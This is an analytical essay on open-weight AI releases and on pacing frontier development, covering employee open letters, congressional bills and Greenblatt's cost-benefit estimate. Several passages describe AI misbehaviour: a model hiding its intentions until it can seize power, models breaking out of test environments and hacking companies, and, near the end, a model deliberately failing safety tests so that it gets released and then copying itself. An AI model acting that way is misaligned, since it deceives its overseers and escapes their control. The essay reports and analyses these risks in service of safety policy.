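*Pacing the Frontier*, the second letter, is about 150 words long. Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees wrote that AI could bring a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. They added that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

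They worried that frontier AI development would speed up and lead to loss of control. But they expected the speed-up to come from AI doing research inside the companies, and they didn't mention published weights or papers. Their letter therefore contains no argument for withholding anything. The acceleration reason for withholding AI is based on the same concern, but they applied it to building models instead of releasing them.

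In the next sentence, they wrote more broadly that society "may need the option to buy time", so that people could deal with "emerging risks", improve security and supervise AI more closely. Better security would also help against criminals, so someone who mainly feared misuse could sign this. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disliked the vagueness. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking, while many signatories meant machines replacing humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

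The employees then explained that they needed a government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Astral Codex Ten reprinted an interpretation of "tools" by Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer. He listed work on treaty design, talks with China, and technology for checking that a treaty is being kept. For example, two countries might agree not to train any model above a certain size until alignment tests reached a set standard. Each would then want proof that the other was not training such a model.

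The Decoder pointed out that the signatories disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether one would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, worried about misuse as well as misalignment, because new models raised the stakes of both every couple of weeks.

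In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called for coordinated pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They said it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the laboratories to work together on it, whereas the employees had asked government to make a slowdown possible.

### Who backed which letter

Companies signed the letter on open weights, while individuals signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The open-weights letter started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Those that joined included EleutherAI and Modal, another company whose systems OpenAI's agents had reached in July. The staff numbers in the table are from a copy of the second letter's list, which had 1,134 names when a GitHub user,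 akrolsmir (2026), saved it as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter came out.

| Company | Letter on open weights | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after the launch | Endorsed it; 330 employees signed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed it; 533 employees signed, including Amodei |
| Google | Signed after the launch | No company endorsement; 191 employees signed |
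| Meta | Signed at the launch | No company endorsement; 62 employees signed |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Signed after the launch | No company endorsement |

The employees who signed were a small minority at each company. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of about 10 per cent at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

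Two safety groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, organised the employees' letter. Alexander gave about a 30 per cent chance to a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had used such groups to make it look less like collusion between competitors. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the rumour had at least some basis. Altman had not signed the letter when Alexander was writing.

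People also questioned the motives behind the companies' letter. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three biggest companies missing from the letter at its launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI and Google then signed, which weakens self-interest as an explanation of their position.

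A second article, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, said the employees' letter came days after "the same labs championed openness". This suggests that the industry contradicted itself within a week. But Anthropic, whose staff supplied nearly half of the signatures on the employees' letter, had not signed the first letter, and Meta's chief scientist was not speaking for Meta when he signed the second.

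### Can a company support both?

OpenAI backed both letters, and its positions are compatible as long as open models stay behind the frontier. Publishing a model that others have already surpassed probably does little to speed up the next advance, so a company can favour publishing it and still want the leading developers to be able to slow down. In its statement endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI also said it hoped to develop the tools together with "the open-source community". The companies opposed only "premature" restrictions on open models, which leaves room for later ones, although they did not indicate when a restriction would stop being premature.

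Their request to keep the frontier "plural" could make a slowdown harder to maintain. They wanted policymakers to avoid restrictions, give startups and researchers more computing power, and invest in shared training data. If this worked, more developers could build the most advanced models, and a slowdown would need the agreement of all of them. If, for illustration, each developer had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them kept to it would be 77 per cent for five developers (0.95^5) and 36 per cent for twenty (0.95^20). Inspections would raise both figures, but with more developers there would be more sites to inspect.

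A pause that covered only closed developers would also let open developers catch up. Most estimates put open models three to seven months behind, so a six-month pause could eliminate the gap.

Open weights would make pacing even harder if the published models could do AI research themselves. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the automated research that worried the employees, and an agreement among the leading companies wouldn't bind them. Limits on large data centres might still work, since large-scale automated research takes many chips.

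A frontier with very few developers also has problems, because an agreement between three companies to slow down could look like a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed one of the letters, expected antitrust difficulties. Someone who fears concentrated power can reasonably want both many developers at the frontier and a way to slow them down, but having more developers makes slowing down harder.

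### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander welcomed *Pacing the Frontier* as a landmark but stayed neutral on open weights. He explains why in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published that August. He thinks people hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. Campaigners should therefore save their influence for dangers where it would be too late to act after the first visible harm.

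He puts an AI takeover in that group. A superintelligent system planning to seize power would try to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and learning how to prevent this could take years. He doesn't think open weights add much to the danger. Nobody knows how to align closed models either, and if companies learn how, they will have about six months to prepare before open models reach the same level.

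Criminal hacking is different because the victims notice. Alexander expects billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and a ban on open weights, long before the internet collapses. He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous. But he thinks fighting the supporters of open weights now would use up all his side's influence and still fail. He also thinks they have a point about users' freedom and deserve the chance to show that defenders can cope.

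Biological attacks worry him more. He notes that the median attack killed nobody among those by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone mailing anthrax might kill two people instead of one, and the government would then step in.

Alexander himself raises the objection that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there may be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking should alarm people enough anyway.

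Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the first reply works. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from giving weak assistance to giving extreme assistance. The chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. If AI makes attempts four times as frequent, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. But if AI also improves four times as fast, the interval shrinks to three months and the chance returns to 61 per cent.

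A warning is also less useful for open weights than for most technologies, because a ban after the first attack would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Alexander's argument holds only if the warning comes while those models are still fairly weak.

The autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks was a small test of his forecast about hacking. It had not led Washington to ban open weights by early December, but the damage may not have been large enough yet.

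### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress introduced bills in response to the summer's events. None had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Throttling here means restraining a particular system, not slowing the field, so the bill addresses loss of control. It could still affect open weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people are running. Alexander had mentioned safety proposals like this, which are not aimed at open weights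 but are hard to reconcile with them.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The oldest of them is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July to provide federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training one. This threshold could help a government monitor how fast developers are scaling up, but it doesn't limit them. Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

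Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, a check before release makes much more sense than a power to intervene later, when people already have copies. But requiring approval for release doesn't by itself prevent a company from building a stronger model and using it privately for research, which the employees expected to be the source of the acceleration.

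The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, addresses speed directly, but most of its announced provisions concern dangerous models. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Transformer reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

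This last power is close to what the employees wanted, except that they had asked for an international effort. A limit imposed by the United States alone would be a unilateral slowdown, which they believe competition discourages. The limit might also come late, since most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

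## Can the two reasons always be kept apart?

A phishing tool raises worries about misuse, while a paper on cheaper training raises worries about acceleration. A model that can do AI research is harder to classify because people can use it to build better AI for either harmful or legitimate purposes. Publishing its weights could help a criminal who wants a better hacking model as well as an honest laboratory that wants to catch up with OpenAI.

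### Models that can do AI research

Two of the five questions that usually separate the reasons don't separate them here. Preventing misuse normally means withholding weights, and slowing the frontier normally means withholding ideas, but a research model's weights matter for both. Safeguards normally do nothing about acceleration, but Anthropic has built some that make Claude less useful for training frontier models. In an open model, users can get around safeguards against either misuse or acceleration by fine-tuning, as Özcan and colleagues warn.

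Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up algorithmic progress to perhaps 1.5 times its normal rate. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, which reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. At 1.5 times the normal rate, developers would find a year's worth of improvements in eight months.

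### How close open models are to the threshold

At least one closed developer has probably passed it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled rests partly on an internal index of its models' abilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic.

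These figures describe overall progress, which comes from both better methods and more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Suppose methods normally contribute *a* to yearly growth and computing power contributes *c*, both measured in logarithms so that they add up. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total requires methods to contribute 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. That is three times if the two contributions were equal, and 2.5 times if computing power contributed half as much as methods. Cotra settles on a range of two to three. Even if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR said would not surprise it, methods would be improving 1.6 times as fast, assuming equal contributions.

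This happened sooner than Greenblatt had expected. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Nobody has published a similar measurement for an open model, so the evidence is indirect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By Raschka's measure, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, released around early September. If general test scores were all that mattered, an open model might already be near Greenblatt's threshold.

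But Anthropic's researchers also use unreleased models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The speed-up also depends on the laboratory's computing power. In Cotra's simplest model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Open weights could multiply a laboratory's labour but would not give it more chips. A laboratory with the same effective labour as Anthropic and a hundredth of its computing power would make about a tenth of the progress.

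danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes the same point about computing power and argues that open models are not about to start improving themselves recursively, meaning that each generation builds a better one. The author discloses working at a company that serves open models. The argument is persuasive about recursive self-improvement, but Greenblatt's threshold is much lower. A model could make researchers 1.5 times as productive at finding methods long before it could replace them.

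A published model that passed the threshold would also help some developers more than others. If the leaders' own models already make their methods improve two or three times as fast, a published model that makes methods improve 1.5 times as fast would add little for them. Developers behind them would speed up but could still fall further behind. The release would let many laboratories build dangerous systems sooner, even if it barely changed when the first one could.

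### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Greenblatt set that threshold in an essay mainly about models that help amateurs make biological weapons. He wrote it soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model. He estimated that publishing the weights of models at this level would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year, averaged over the possible outcomes. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic, so the most likely death toll in any one year is far lower.

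He compared this with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. He put the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million, and thought open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19.

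The estimate depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt an attack, which Greenblatt admitted was very uncertain. He thought a few well-publicised attacks might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. The estimate also assumes that advice from a model makes attackers more likely to succeed in practice, which the laboratory trial with novices described earlier did not establish. Greenblatt thought better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that removing virology from a model's training data might cut that risk to a half or a third.

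Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights were that large, but he thought such releases were probably worthwhile on balance because of their effect on a larger danger.

He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or 1.6 billion of the about 8 billion people alive. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model however they like, study it without its refusals and examine its internal workings. They also show the public what AI can do. The releases would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

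That reduction is so small that the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open weights make takeover more or less likely. If they raised the risk by one part in 16,000, they would double the harm instead of cancelling it. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also help outsiders advance AI capabilities, which he thought was probably bad, or slow the leading companies by reducing their revenue. He thought the net effect was favourable but did not calculate it.

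Greenblatt did not want to campaign for the releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that published such a model without the approval of an impartial body would be acting aggressively. But he advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against the releases or claim they did more harm than good. He thought these people should instead criticise companies for poor testing or breaking their own safety commitments. He expected his view to change if the companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, since open weights would then add less.

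### What others replied

One commenter thought Greenblatt overestimated the benefit to safety research. The commenter had looked for safety research using the full weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found very little, because researchers mostly used much smaller models. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones, keeping most of the benefit with less risk. Another participant replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would move to larger ones.

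Someone else pointed out that terrorists could already do a lot of damage cheaply without biological weapons, but rarely try. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but didn't think anyone could be confident the number was small enough. Another reader thought his 0.1 per cent was too low.

In a further objection, one commenter connected the two dangers Greenblatt had weighed against each other. The commenter said COVID-19 seemed to have made societies more reactive and worse at reasoning. If a wave of biological attacks did the same while governments were deciding how to handle very powerful AI, misuse could make a takeover more likely. Greenblatt's calculation includes the deaths from an attack but not this effect, and by the arithmetic above, even a very small increase in the risk of takeover could outweigh those deaths.

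### Racing to prevent misuse

Fear of misuse can also be a reason to develop AI faster. According to an argument that circulated in 2023, this is true for developers who worry mostly about misuse and believe they are more trustworthy than their rivals. Whoever first controls extremely powerful AI may be able to dominate everyone else, so these developers want to get there before someone worse does. They may also expect a dangerous period when ordinary people can use AI to make weapons and no AI is yet strong enough to stop them. They might then want to shorten that period by building a defensive system quickly. Because users find ways around safeguards, these developers also have a reason to release as little as possible in the meantime.

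Such a company would withhold nearly everything and work as fast as it could. Someone who wanted weights kept from criminals would approve of the secrecy, but the speed would alarm anyone who wanted more time to make AI safe. Amodei's wish to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian governments is partly similar, though he would rely on restricting their access to chips as well as on American progress.

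The weak premise is the developers' confidence in themselves. Five companies can each race because they believe they are the most trustworthy, but at most one of them can be right. Racing also leaves developers less time to understand a model and tempts them to fix each fault in the quickest way that works. Restricting access can limit misuse, but it doesn't help if the system itself is unsafe.

In the discussion that followed, one participant wanted to persuade developers that the race was suicidal because nobody knew how to control the resulting AI. Another thought this would not persuade anyone who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, since the winner might still gain enormously. This participant thought it better to argue that no company has the right to impose a 10 per cent risk on everyone else. Someone can make that argument against racing and still accept that rivals might misuse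 AI.

### A hostile state

A hostile government could both misuse a model and compete with its developer. The two concerns often overlap, since people fear such a state catching up mainly because of what its army or police would do with better AI.

Timing can help separate the two reasons. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argues that China, Russia and other authoritarian states are already using models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. This is misuse of existing models, and keeping chips from China does not take away the copies governments already have. Chip restrictions could still delay catch-up, which involves building a stronger model later.

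Fine-tuning doesn't fit this division. One of Greenblatt's commenters suggested that North Korea probably couldn't train a frontier model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune a published one on a large scale, for uses including weapons development. North Korea would then be both using the weights and building something more dangerous than the developer released. Calling this only misuse or only catch-up would be arbitrary, and someone deciding whether to publish the weights wouldn't need to choose between the two labels.

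### Copies nobody controls

A model might also cause harm on its own, without a malicious user or a faster competitor. Another of Greenblatt's commenters described a model that deliberately does badly on its developer's safety tests so that the developer wrongly judges it safe to publish. Once the weights are published, copies of the model might obtain computing power and make further copies of themselves. Greenblatt counted this ability as another point at which open weights would probably become harmful.

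*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* says there is essentially no plan for this problem. Even if Anthropic learns to control Claude, that wouldn't protect anyone from an open model that other people run with few or no precautions. The essay's author had raised a similar worry with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Kokotajlo replied that closed models would by then be so far ahead that their owners could find and stop anyone using an open model to build a biological weapon.

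That reply is about terrorists, so it addresses misuse. The same powerful systems might also catch a stray copy, but only if someone monitored computers all over the world. The essay argues that no single country could impose such surveillance, that nobody could set it up in about two years, and that many people would rightly fear it. Alexander more modestly expected closed developers to have about six months' warning. That warning helps only if tests on the closed model reveal a fault that the open one shares, and the tests might miss the fault if the model deliberately fails them.

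### Does sorting the reasons accuse people of hiding their motives?

When someone has warned about biological weapons, asking whether they worry more about the speed of AI development can sound like accusing them of using the warning as a cover. Many people in these debates suspect each other. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay dismissed much AI safety work as "self-serving nonsense" because employees with large stakes in closed AI companies also said that open AI would be disastrous. But Greenblatt had just advised people who feared a takeover not to oppose these releases. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) finds self-interest on every side and suggests that people may be keeping the debate shallow on purpose.

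Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give a more charitable explanation. They think most disagreements about publishing AI research come from different beliefs about three questions. The first is how serious the risks are, including the risk that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich organisations. The second is whether withholding works, since another group may publish the same thing, though even a delay can give defenders time. The third is whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, which would make it worth developing careful habits now.

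Two people can fear the same misuse and disagree about releasing a model without either being dishonest. Some people value openness for its own sake and would object to any restriction. But *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper by Whittlestone and Ovadya, argues that openness has several aspects, and that not every kind of caution conflicts with all of them.

Their scheme does not cover the acceleration reason. They discuss misuse as the risk of openness and treat faster scientific progress as a benefit. Beliefs about whether AI is advancing too fast would have to be added as a fourth kind.

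Motives do matter when the public has to take a company's word for something. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions, partly so that laboratories could not cite misuse "as an excuse" for keeping discoveries to themselves. Acceleration can be used as an excuse in the same way. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might speed up other developers, METR kept the right to disclose that its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

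### Harms that need both malice and development

Most of these cases can be classified without guessing at motives, by asking whether the harm requires someone who intends it and whether it requires someone to build a more capable or more specialised model.

| Example | Needs someone who intends harm? | Needs a further model? | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster runs a downloaded model | Yes | No | Misuse |
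| Honest laboratories use a research model and reach dangerous systems sooner | No | Yes | Acceleration |
| A published model spreads copies of itself | No | No | Loss of control |
| A hostile government fine-tunes published weights for weapons research | Yes | Yes | Misuse and acceleration together |

The distinction holds in the first two rows, even when one model causes both harms. A research model poses a problem of speed when an honest laboratory uses it and a problem of misuse when a criminal uses it without modifying it. A developer can estimate the two harms separately and add them up. Greenblatt's case shows that the total may also include a benefit to safety research.

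Self-spreading copies need the third category, because neither good intentions nor a halt to further development would prevent the harm.

The distinction fails only in the last row. There, the government has to both want the weapon and build the model, so removing either condition prevents the harm. Counting that harm under both misuse and acceleration would exaggerate the danger. A critic can rebut the whole argument by disproving either part, for instance by showing that the government lacks the chips to fine-tune such a large model.
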